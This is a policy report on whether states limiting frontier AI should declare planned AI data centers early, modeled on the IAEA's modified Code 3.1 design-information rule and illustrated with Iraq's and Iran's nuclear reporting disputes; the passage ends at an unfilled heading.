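# Advance notice of planned AI data centers under an international agreement

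## What advance notice is and what it is meant to achieve

Advance notice is a duty to declare a facility before it exists. Suppose a group of states has agreed to limit the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and one of them approves a data center that will draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Should that state tell the others when it decides to build, or only once the chips are running? Nuclear safeguards already use the earlier date. Under modified Code 3.1, a state must give inspectors a description of a nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build or authorize one. No AI agreement in force contains such a duty. One of the newest texts, the San Francisco Declaration, was signed by officials of ten states in November 2026 and aims to stop the unauthorized transfer or misuse of AI technology (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive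 AI technology*).

The later date is ambiguous for large sites because they open building by building. At Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, two buildings were operating in March 2026 while others still lacked equipment. The computing equipment in those two buildings could draw 206 megawatts, according to the research organization Epoch AI. By late 2026, the equipment across the whole site could draw 824 megawatts.

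### AI data centers and their size

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the practical reasons why proposals for AI agreements focus on computing power. Developers of leading models need it, and the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Inspectors can count chips, and states can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

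An AI data center is a place where many such chips work together. Epoch AI, which catalogs the largest sites, defines it as one or more buildings that are near each other, share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. Its rule of thumb for "near" is less than 10 kilometers. A campus of several halls therefore counts as one data center. If each hall counted separately, a builder could avoid a duty to declare by splitting a large project into small ones that fall below the limit.

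Outsiders have difficulty telling which data centers meet the definition. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) lists 9,946 data centers worldwide from public sources. Of 451 candidates that looked relevant to AI, only 181 had enough public evidence to meet the study's criteria for an AI site. The study left the other 270 unresolved and did not count them as ordinary data centers.

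The size of a site can be described in megawatts, which measure the electrical power it can draw, or in H100-equivalents, which measure its computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second, then dividing by 1.979 × 10^15, the value for one H100.

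Outsiders can estimate a data center's power needs from its cooling equipment, substations and permits, and the builder has to plan for that power early. But states that want to limit AI care about computing capacity, and how much computing a megawatt supports depends on the chips, which are installed late.

Ten thousand H100 chips need about 10 to 13 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the lower figure. The upper one follows from *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), which puts the peak draw of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. This range covers only the computing equipment (its "IT power"). Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% by Epoch AI's estimate, so a capacity in megawatts means little unless it is clear whether it refers to the equipment or the whole facility.

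Newer chips do more work per watt. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips achieved 1.9 times the throughput of an H100 cluster on the same power budget, despite having fewer chips. Epoch AI's estimates for four of the largest sites also show the difference between chips. The last column is power divided by computing capacity.

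| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 12.7 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 8.5 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 8.1 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 8.3 |

New Carlisle has the largest power supply of any known site but ranks third in computing capacity. This mismatch makes it hard to set a limit for planned sites. A limit in megawatts allows more computing capacity with each new generation of chips, while a limit in H100-equivalents requires a state to predict at the planning stage which chips the owner will buy.

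### How states check an agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as a way to make one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually by finding violations. Verification has four steps: declaration, inspection, comparison with outside evidence, and response.

Each state begins by declaring its large AI data centers to whoever checks compliance. That may be the other states or an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A site reported this way is called a declared facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which organizations report both the computing capacity they own and what they use it for.

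Inspectors then visit the declared facilities. They can count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave, which Scher and Thiergart think is possible immediately, given access. To check what the chips are doing, inspectors would need additional tools, such as devices that record power use or intercept the data that chips exchange. Much of that technology still needs development.

Visits to declared facilities give little information about sites that a state has left out of its declarations, so the checkers also compare the declarations with satellite images, electricity records, chip sales, whistleblower reports and intelligence findings. Public evidence alone leaves large gaps. Epoch AI catalogs sites using news, satellite images and its earlier research, giving priority to the biggest. It estimated on December 3, 2026 that its catalog covered 46% of the world's working AI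 computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

If something does not match, the other states have to respond. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest measures that escalate from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, and then to a temporary pause of the site or partial penalties. For serious violations, they list options including sanctions, export controls and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack. In the nuclear system, the IAEA refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and does not impose penalties itself.

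Advance notice means declaring a data center before it is built. Inspectors can then visit the construction site, analysts can compare the declaration with newly cleared land, and governments can object while the project is still a plan. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses a different kind of notice, in which a developer informs its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, when the data center already exists.

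Advance notice also would not address chips that are already in place when an agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to declare most of those when they join. A state that intends to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, as Baker and colleagues argue. Early and accurate notice from honest states adds little protection if another state can easily build data centers in secret.

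### What earlier notice could achieve

Notice at the planning stage has three main claimed benefits, all of which need testing: it gives states time to negotiate before anyone has spent the money, it leads to buildings that inspectors can check, and it means that an undeclared site, if discovered, is a clear breach.

The case for negotiating early rests on cost. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of IT power at $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and network equipment and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. A government that objects once a site is running is asking the owner to write off most of that sum, rather than just to change a plan. If notice came after the buildings were up but before the chips arrived, the owner could still avoid about two thirds of the cost, unless it had already committed to buying the chips.

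It is less clear whether notice would give the parties enough time to act. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. American and Soviet negotiators needed nine years, with interruptions, to reach the START nuclear arms treaty of 1991. The draft AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites START as a precedent. An argument about one site, under rules that both sides have already accepted, should be much quicker. But a rival could also use that time to start a larger site of its own.

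The claim about buildings is based on nuclear practice. IAEA inspectors visit facilities during construction and compare them with the declared design to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest that similar visits could show that an AI data center has no concealed room for undeclared chips. With enough warning, architects could also leave space for cameras and measuring devices.

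An agreement without advance notice would probably not lose a great deal. Baker and colleagues list design checks among their supplementary methods, which cover only a small part of the task or could be evaded by a determined state. They also think that engineers could retrofit some versions of the monitoring devices to chips already in use. An owner who gave no early notice could still accept inspection later, at more expense and with more disruption, but this would not work for a room that the builders closed off before inspectors saw it.

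If states must declare a data center when they decide to build it, failing to do so is itself a breach, and nobody has to prove what the chips would have computed. Suppose a satellite image shows an undeclared, half-finished campus with rows of cooling units. If declarations were due only when the chips start running, the state would have broken no rule and could reply that it was going to report the site later. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate with checks as a procedural violation, and that the other parties could presume it hides a more serious one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

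All this assumes that someone finds the site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, are still mostly detectable if the owner does not try to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Their threshold is based on a single analysis, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. They cannot rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden if their owners actively concealed them.

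Someone also has to show that the building is an AI data center. A state could say that it is an ordinary data center, or that nobody has yet decided which chips to install. Public evidence settles only 181 of the 451 candidates in the worldwide inventory, so either claim would often be hard to refute without a visit.

Earlier notice also has drawbacks. A declaration reveals the location and size of a state's planned computing capacity, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that such basic facts could give away other strategic information. Baker and colleagues are less worried. They regard facts about ownership as far less sensitive than models or algorithms, and although an adversary could use a list of sites to choose military targets, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Early declarations would also be wrong more often, because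 plans change. Epoch AI gives the example of Microsoft, which paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking, or recording where each AI chip goes from the factory onward, to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. The chip supply chain is narrow, covert sites may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training will allow many smaller data centers to work as one. They still recommend monitoring both chips and data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking worked fully, states would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach an unmonitored site.

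If they are right, the legal argument for advance notice is somewhat weaker, since an undeclared building without chips is not much of a threat. The argument about timing is unaffected, because chip tracking starts at the factory, and by the time a shipment reveals where a new site is, its owner may have finished the building.

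## How the nuclear rule on early design information works

Modified Code 3.1 is one entry in a technical document that the IAEA agrees separately with each state. Its legal force comes from a safeguards agreement, which in turn gets its force from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970.

### The legal layers

The NPT requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It leaves the details to a safeguards agreement between each state and the IAEA. All of these agreements are based on the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, a model that governments negotiated in 1970 and 1971.

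Paragraph 42 of the model requires a state to supply design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility", and leaves the specific time limits to the subsidiary arrangements. Paragraph 45 extends the duty to modifications, which the state must describe early enough for inspectors to adjust their procedures. Paragraph 46 lists what the IAEA may use the information for, such as choosing where to measure nuclear material and where to install surveillance. Under paragraph 47, the agency must re-examine the information when operating conditions or inspection methods change, and under paragraph 48 it may send inspectors to check the facility against the description.

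The subsidiary arrangements are the lowest layer. Paragraph 39 requires the state and the IAEA to write them, and allows changes to them without amending the safeguards agreement. An IAEA template, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), has a general part that applies to the whole state and an attachment for each facility. Code 3.1, in the general part, lists what a state must report about its facilities, and by when. The government and the IAEA can amend it through an exchange of notes.

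This structure makes a deadline easy to change, because nobody has to reopen a treaty. It also means that a new deadline binds a state only after that state has accepted it. Paragraph 39 provides only for changes that both sides agree to. The central legal question in Iran's case is whether a state can stop applying a change it once accepted.

### The two versions of Code 3.1

Until 1992 the standard text of Code 3.1 contained one deadline for new facilities. The modified text has four.

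| What the state must provide | Original Code 3.1 | Modified Code 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First information on a new facility | Normally at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives | As soon as the decision to construct, or to authorize construction, is taken, whichever is earlier |
| Updates as the design develops | No separate requirement | Early in project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning |
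| Questionnaire on the planned design | No separate requirement | At least 180 days before construction starts |
| Questionnaire on the finished design | Normally at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives | At least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives |

The original deadline was counted back from the date nuclear material would arrive at the plant. The state chose that date, so there was no fixed time for reporting, as *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) notes. If a plant took six years from the decision to build it to the first delivery of uranium, the state could keep it secret from the IAEA for the first five and a half years without breaking any rule.

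Under the modified text, a facility already under construction when a safeguards agreement takes effect counts as an existing facility, and the state must send a completed questionnaire within 60 days. An AI agreement would need a similar provision, because many large sites would be partly built when it took effect. The early deadline applies only to facilities. For new locations that will hold small amounts of nuclear material, the duty to provide information still begins 180 days before the material arrives.

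### Why the IAEA changed the rule

Iraq had a safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its three declared facilities (two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Al Tuwaitha research center). After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider powers. The inspectors then found a nuclear weapons program that Iraq had run in other buildings at Al Tuwaitha and at sites elsewhere in the country.

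Some of the secret plants, such as a uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira and an enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya, already contained nuclear material, so Iraq had broken its agreement under any version of Code 3.1. Three other large sites, Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer, were well under construction but had not yet received nuclear material. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Iraq had no firm obligation to tell the IAEA about these three sites until 180 days before it introduced nuclear material there.

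An earlier deadline would probably not have exposed the program, because a government that concealed working plants would hardly have declared unfinished ones. The benefit would have been legal, since Iraq would have been in breach from the day it decided to build each plant. Someone would still have had to find the plants. At least one government suspected Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up a tip about it, because the agency would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection, the procedure for visiting places outside its routine access.

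The old deadline also caused problems with states that had nothing to hide. In practice, they sent their information 30 to 180 days before nuclear material arrived. By then, construction was often too far along for inspectors to check features that were easy to see only at an earlier stage. A paper approved in 1992 by the IAEA's Board of Governors, its 35-state policy-making body, gives further reasons for earlier notice. With more time, designers could include features that make inspection easier, IAEA staff could develop new methods where a plant needed them, the agency could budget for the work, and technicians could install monitoring equipment during construction.

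IAEA staff first proposed the change in November 1991. Their stated aims were to make it less likely that a state could get a facility ready to operate without the IAEA knowing, to remove any ambiguity about whether a state intended to put a new facility under safeguards, and to give inspectors time to plan. The second aim applies most closely to an undeclared, half-finished data center.

Several governments on the Board had practical objections. Germany, Canada, Cuba and Egypt argued that it would be hard to know at the start of a project which information was relevant. India and Zaire thought that such early information would be trivial and expensive to collect. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign companies sometimes design a facility, and a state would need their consent to pass on the plans. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, proposed a compromise in which states would supply information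 in stages.

The final text is close to the Brazilian idea. It requires only basic facts at first and more as the design develops, which answers the objection about relevance and much of the objection about cost. India and Pakistan objected instead that the existing rules were adequate and the IAEA should enforce them better. They were partly right about Iraq, where inspectors had paid little attention to anything undeclared. But better enforcement could not have made Iraq's silence about Ash Sharqat a breach, because the existing rules permitted it. India and Pakistan don't belong to the NPT, and according to Rosenthal and colleagues, they took this position because they wanted to avoid changes that might affect the limited safeguards they had accepted.

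The Board approved the new rule in February 1992, about three months after it was proposed. That is weak evidence that an AI agreement would be approved as quickly. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia all endorsed the rule, but as recognized nuclear-weapon states they had only voluntary safeguards agreements, so it would place little burden on them. In an AI agreement, the states that build the most data centers would have to accept the duty themselves.

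### From first notice to inspection

The process begins with a short notice. According to the 1992 Board paper, the state identifies the facility and gives its general character, purpose, nominal capacity and location. It adds whatever it already knows about the layout and how nuclear material will move through the plant. IAEA analysts can then follow the site in satellite images and compare the stated capacity with the state's other plans. They cannot test whether the stated purpose is true, because there is nothing yet to inspect.

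More information follows during the preliminary design. Changes are still cheap at this stage, so it is the best time for the IAEA to ask for them. The IAEA has no veto, though, and the 1992 paper requires any change it proposes to be consistent with economic and safe operation and to avoid delaying construction.

The state then completes a design information questionnaire, a standard form that differs by type of facility. Under paragraph 43 of the IAEA's model agreement, the design information covers the layout of important equipment, the location and flow of nuclear material, the features that help to contain it or keep it under surveillance, and the procedures for measuring and recording it. The official estimate for completing the US version of one such form, the IAEA's *Critical (Sub-Critical) Facilities*, is 360 hours, or nine weeks for one full-time employee.

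Under modified Code 3.1, the state completes the questionnaire twice, first from the preliminary construction plans and later from the building as built. Inspectors can compare the two versions and ask about every difference. A builder who wants an extra room must therefore either include it in the plans and explain it, or keep it out of the documents and hide it from inspectors.

States insisted from the beginning on limits to the questionnaire. Article 8 of the IAEA's standard agreement allows the agency to request only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers some design information especially sensitive, it can have inspectors read the documents on its premises instead of sending them to the agency. Owners of AI data centers would probably want the same protection for the layout of their computing halls.

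IAEA staff next examine the documents. They divide the plant into areas where they can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves, choose the measuring points, and decide where to use seals or cameras. They may notice that the plant has more capacity than its stated purpose requires, or that material could leave by a route that nobody measures. But they are only comparing the documents with each other and with what engineers know about such plants, so the examination gives no evidence that the builder is following the drawings.

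That evidence comes from inspectors' visits, which the IAEA calls design information verification. During construction, inspectors can see what concrete will later cover. The 1992 paper describes verification as a continuing right, with visits during construction, commissioning and operation, and after the facility closes. Since 1995 the IAEA has also been able to take dust samples during these visits. Laboratories can detect single particles of nuclear material in them, but only if somebody has already handled such material there.

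The right to return is useful only if inspectors exercise it. Rosenthal and colleagues found that before 1991, inspectors rarely rechecked design information after the first check. Checks are now more regular, at least at some sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report on Iran, describes a June 2026 visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant as part of a quarterly routine. Inspectors verified the design and examined updated questionnaires for three reactor units.

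The same report shows how little the IAEA can learn from a declaration without a visit. Iran had declared an enrichment plant, and the IAEA planned to examine the plant's documents and verify its design in June 2025, but canceled both when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. In February 2026, the IAEA offered to examine the documents either at the plant or at an office in Tehran. Four months later, it still did not know the plant's exact location.

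None of these steps can reveal a facility that the state has not declared. Inspectors visited Al Tuwaitha for years while Iraq did secret work in neighboring buildings, because they had routine access only to agreed points within the declared facilities. To inspect undeclared places, the IAEA depends on special inspections. By early 1993 it had carried out only one, in Romania, at the government's request. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea that year, the government refused. The Board reported the matter to the UN Security Council, which failed to make North Korea comply.

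### How states adopted the rule

The Board could not impose the modified version, so it called on states to provide early information and asked them to adapt their subsidiary arrangements "where appropriate". Some states had little to change because they already sent information in stages. The new wording in the IAEA's template dates from July 1992, so states that negotiated subsidiary arrangements after that could start from it. The IAEA had to arrange amendments with the other states one by one.

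This took more than a decade. In 1996 IAEA staff still listed early design information among the measures they wanted to implement. Iran accepted the modified rule only in February 2003, eleven years after the Board's decision, and stopped applying it in February 2021. According to the IAEA, by June 2026 Iran was the only state not applying the rule among those with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

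The rule therefore came to apply in nearly all the states it was meant for without a new treaty, but slowly. Nuclear plants take so long to build that a delay of some years was tolerable. Large AI data centers are built much faster, so an agreement that left the deadline to later bilateral talks could miss several generations of them. It would be better to write the deadline into the main text, even though this would make it harder to adjust.

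A government that accepts the rule must usually also get the information from the company or agency that runs the project. The IAEA's *Enhancing National Safeguards Infrastructure to Support the Introduction of Nuclear Power* (2023) advises states that they need national laws and regulations to meet their reporting duties in full. Without a domestic law, a ministry may be unable to make a builder hand over its plans on time.

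### How the Additional Protocol differs

Iraq's program also led to a second reform, the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The Board approved the model text in May 1997. Article 2.a.(x) of that text requires a state to declare its general plans for developing its nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the appropriate national authorities have approved them. The fuel cycle is the chain of plants that runs from uranium mines to waste stores.

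These declarations cover plans further in the future than Code 3.1 notices do, but they contain less detail. A state might report that it intends to build three reactors within the decade, before it has chosen a site or a supplier. At that stage it does not have to fill in a design questionnaire, and inspectors have no building to visit. Code 3.1 applies to one identified facility and starts a series of documents and checks. The IAEA can compare the two. If a ten-year plan includes three reactors but only two Code 3.1 notices arrive, the agency has a reason to ask about the third.

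Early design information and declarations of future plans also have different legal bases. When IAEA staff reviewed their powers in 1996, they concluded that three paragraphs of the model agreement, including 42 and 45, already entitled them to early design information. They found no such basis for declarations of future plans, which would need new authority. A state can therefore be subject to modified Code 3.1 without having to tell the IAEA about its longer-term plans. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted an Additional Protocol. Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico, which all had more than one nuclear facility, had not.

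The protocol also gives inspectors access to every building on the site of a declared facility, and to other places if they have a question about a declaration. This access addresses the problem at Al Tuwaitha, which earlier declarations could not have solved. An AI agreement that copied only the early deadline would leave out the larger of the two reforms.

### When a decision counts as a decision

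The timing of the first notice under modified Code 3.1 depends on the date of a decision, but the rule does not define what counts as a decision. The 1992 Board paper adds only that the decision comes well before construction begins. A reactor project needs many approvals, including those for a national energy plan, a site, a budget, a supplier contract and a construction license. The IAEA's guidance for countries planning their first nuclear plant divides the work among the government, the regulator and the future owner, each of which makes its own decisions. A state that wants to delay notice can describe all the early decisions as studies.

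Because of the words "whichever is earlier", a state that has decided to build cannot wait for its own regulator to issue a license before reporting the project. The words help less when a private company is the builder. Its directors may commit money long before any official has to authorize the project, and the text does not specify whether a company's decision triggers the duty to report. This matters more for data centers than for reactors, because private companies build most large data centers.

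Another weakness is that the state reports on itself. It does not have to send the IAEA the minutes of the meeting where ministers made the decision, and outsiders can only estimate the date of that decision from public announcements, contracts, license applications or work on the ground. If a notice arrives a year late, the state can claim it decided last week, and the IAEA may be unable to prove otherwise.

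The questionnaire due 180 days before construction is easier to enforce. Satellite images can show roughly when excavation began, and if the IAEA had not received the questionnaire 180 days before that, the state is late, whatever it says about its decision. But Code 3.1 does not define the start of construction, so a state could call the first months of earthworks site preparation. The state and the IAEA may also agree on a later date for completing a questionnaire, although the IAEA's template does not provide for this with the first notice. A breach also becomes visible only when digging starts, after the time that early notice should have provided has passed.

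The European Union has tried to define more firmly when reporting must begin. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492* (2025) approved new rules under which the operator of a planned nuclear facility reports directly to the European Commission. The operator must send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has defined the main design options. It must provide basic facts about the owner, location, purpose and capacity by the time it first applies for a construction license.

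The phrase "main design options" is about as vague as "decision", but the regulator can confirm when it received a license application. Inspectors could therefore check at least the latest date by which the information was due. This works only for projects that need a license, and a government building a secret plant for its own military would be unlikely to apply for one.

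## Iran's disputes over when a facility must be declared

Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in February 2003, went back to the older version in March 2007, resumed the modified version in January 2016 under a nuclear deal, and stopped again in February 2021. The IAEA holds that the modified version has bound Iran continuously since 2003, while Iran holds that it owes design information only 180 days before nuclear material reaches a new plant. Since June 2025, war has made it harder to separate the effects of late notice from those of bombing and refused access.

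### Acceptance and the first halt

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The centrifuges in such a plant raise the share of uranium-235 and can produce either reactor fuel or material for weapons. The plant did not yet contain nuclear material, so Iran could argue that it did not owe the IAEA any design information under the original Code 3.1. The head of the IAEA visited in February 2003, and Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 that month.

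Under the new rule, Iran told the IAEA in May 2003 that it intended to build the IR-40, a heavy-water research reactor at Arak. Reactors of this type are well suited to producing plutonium, the other main material for nuclear weapons. Iran gave this notice before construction, which began the next year.

In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council imposed sanctions and added a second round on 24 March 2007. Five days later Iran wrote to the IAEA that it had "suspended" modified Code 3.1, which its parliament had not ratified, and would "revert" to the 1976 version. An IAEA report of 23 May 2007 records the letter and the agency's reply, which asked Iran to reconsider. Iran did not, and in later notes to the agency it said it had applied the modified rule voluntarily and had stopped because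 of the Security Council's resolutions, which it called illegal.

### Arak and Darkhovin

Iran had already declared the Arak reactor, so the dispute there was about visits. In April 2007 Iran refused a planned visit to verify the reactor's design. It argued that the 1976 text did not require it to provide design information yet, so inspectors had nothing to verify. The IAEA answered that its right to verify designs comes from Article 48 of the safeguards agreement and continues through every stage of construction.

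Inspectors entered the site in July 2007, but after August 2008 Iran kept them out until August 2009. By early 2009 the builders had finished the dome over the reactor and the roofs of other buildings, and the IAEA reported that satellite images could no longer show progress inside.

The IAEA had the better argument about Arak, because Article 48 does not depend on the deadlines in Code 3.1. Even so, a disagreement about when documents were due kept the agency from visiting for a year, and the reactor building was enclosed during that time. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by giving inspectors a right to visit construction sites whether or not any documents are due.

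The dispute over a planned power reactor at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran, was closer to the purpose of the modified rule. Iran had announced the reactor, and in late 2007 the IAEA asked for preliminary design information. The modified rule made this information due once Iran decided to build, while the older rule let Iran wait for years. Iran did not send even limited information until September 2009. Nobody accused Iran of hiding the reactor, so the delay mainly left the IAEA less time to plan. The planned plant is now among Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities.

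### Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom, and said their intelligence agencies had followed it for years. Western officials believed that Iran disclosed the plant only because it had learned that they knew about it. Inspectors visited the plant, called Fordow, in late October. They found construction well advanced and space for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none installed.

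Whether the letter was late depends on which version of Code 3.1 applied.

Under the original version, Iran's letter about Fordow was early. Centrifuges there first received uranium in December 2011, so design information was due in mid-June 2011, about 21 months after the letter. Iran had told inspectors that it planned to start the plant during 2011, and even a January 1 start would have put the deadline in July 2010.

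Under the modified version, Iran was late even by its own account. It told the IAEA that its military had allocated the site to the atomic energy organization in the second half of 2007, as a backup in case Natanz was attacked, and that construction of the plant then began. The letter therefore came more than 20 months after the decision. Iran had also missed the deadline for the questionnaire on the planned design, which is due before construction starts.

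Iran replied that the modified rule no longer applied to it after March 2007. Even by that argument, Iran broke a rule it accepted at the time if it decided to build Fordow before 29 March 2007. The IAEA's report of 16 November 2009 gives some reasons to suspect that it did. Satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work had begun in 2006. But Iran said that it had prepared the site as a general emergency shelter, and tunneling alone is not enough to determine a site's purpose. The IAEA could not establish from outside when Iran made the decision.

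On 27 November 2009 the IAEA Board found that Iran's silence about the plant had been inconsistent with its obligations under the subsidiary arrangements. The Board urged Iran to stop building it and to confirm that it had not decided on any others. Two days later Iran announced plans for ten more enrichment plants, and it later declined to give the IAEA early information about them. Iran has since declared only one new enrichment plant. A government can announce projects for political effect, so inspectors cannot treat every announcement as a decision to build.

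### The 2015 deal and the second halt

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, accepting limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Under the deal it also agreed to implement modified Code 3.1 in full, and it began doing so in January 2016.

In January 2018 Iran notified the IAEA that it had decided to build nuclear propulsion for ships in the future. The IAEA asked for details, and Iran replied that the project would not involve any facility for the first five years. The notice was early, which is the rule's purpose, but it contained hardly anything inspectors could check.

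The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits step by step. After the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law to suspend parts of the deal, including the extra inspections under the Additional Protocol, as USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* recounts. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the protocol and modified Code 3.1.

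In June 2023, Iran's atomic energy organization wrote on its website that it had chosen locations for new power reactors and a new research reactor. In November its head, Mohammad Eslami, said that excavation for the main building of the IR-360 reactor would begin within days. The organization also reported on its website that construction of a plant called Iran Hormoz had started on the president's orders. The IAEA has not received early design information for any of the new reactors Iran announced.

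If the modified rule applies, these projects are the clearest breach of it, because Iran itself published the evidence of its decisions. Under the original rule Iran was not late, since the reactors were years away from receiving fuel. The IAEA learned from the public statements that the projects existed and roughly what they were for, but the statements did not include plans that inspectors could compare with the buildings.

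### The legal arguments

The IAEA's case rests on Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since May 1974, which allows the two sides to change the subsidiary arrangements only by agreement. They agreed to a change in 2003. Returning to the older text would be another change, to which the IAEA has never consented. In February 2024 the agency again told Iran that it could not modify or suspend the arrangements on its own, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board took the same position in November 2024, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) repeats it.

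Iran has given several reasons for not applying the modified rule. In 2007 it argued that parliament had not ratified the rule. Iran's constitution does require parliamentary approval for international agreements, but Article 39 of the safeguards agreement does not mention ratification and is meant to let the two sides adjust details without amending the agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also bars a state from using domestic law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. A state can claim that its consent was invalid only if that consent violated a domestic rule of fundamental importance and the violation was obvious to others. Iran signed the convention but never ratified it, but most lawyers regard the bar on citing domestic law as customary law, which binds all states. Iran also applied the modified rule for four years before raising the objection, which weakens its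 case.

The same reasoning applies to the law that Iran's parliament passed in 2020. That law may make it illegal for Iranian officials to comply, but it does not change Iran's obligations to the IAEA.

Iran also describes its use of the rule as voluntary. That fits how it treated the Additional Protocol, which it signed in 2003 and never brought into force, but Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 as a change to arrangements that were already binding. The IAEA's June 2026 report reflects this difference. It describes the halt to modified Code 3.1 as contrary to the safeguards agreement and to Security Council and Board resolutions, but cites only the resolutions for the halt to the protocol.

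After 2021 Iran based its case mainly on the 2015 nuclear deal, whose paragraphs 26 and 36 allowed it to stop performing its commitments if others reimposed sanctions or failed to perform theirs. Because the United States had reimposed sanctions, Iran had a reasonable claim that it was free of commitments made in the deal. But if the duty to give early notice came from the 2003 exchange, leaving the deal could not end it. In Iran's favor, the deal listed the rule among the things Iran would do in exchange for sanctions relief, which would have been unnecessary if everyone had agreed that the rule was already in effect. The IAEA can answer that states often repeat an existing duty in a new agreement because one of them has stopped performing it.

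Iran's strongest point is about how serious the breach is. Article 42 of the agreement requires design information "as early as possible", and the IAEA had accepted the 180-day version as satisfying that article for many years. In March 2009 the agency's legal adviser told the Board that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements, but that it was difficult to conclude that reporting under the older text was in itself non-compliance with the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, so the adviser's view implies that a state could ignore the early deadline without the Board having to report it.

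The Security Council temporarily closed this gap in June 2010, when resolution 1929 required Iran to comply with its safeguards agreement "fully and without qualification", including modified Code 3.1. That order lapsed when the nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. In September 2025 the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the old sanctions from returning. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that four members supported it and nine opposed it, and that the United States announced the sanctions would return after 27 September. The European Union considers six earlier resolutions, including 1929, to be back in force, but Iran, Russia and China reject this. With no Council order in force between February 2021 and September 2025, the IAEA's case depended on Article 39 and the 2003 exchange.

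The IAEA is right, on the text of the agreement, that Iran could not withdraw from the rule unilaterally. The agreement provides for arbitration of disputes about its interpretation, except those over certain findings by the Board, but in almost two decades neither side has taken the question to a tribunal, and no court or arbitrator has ruled on it. Writing the notice duty into the main text of an AI agreement would prevent only part of this dispute. The text should also state whether a party may suspend the duty, and name a body that must decide disputes quickly.

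### The Isfahan enrichment plant

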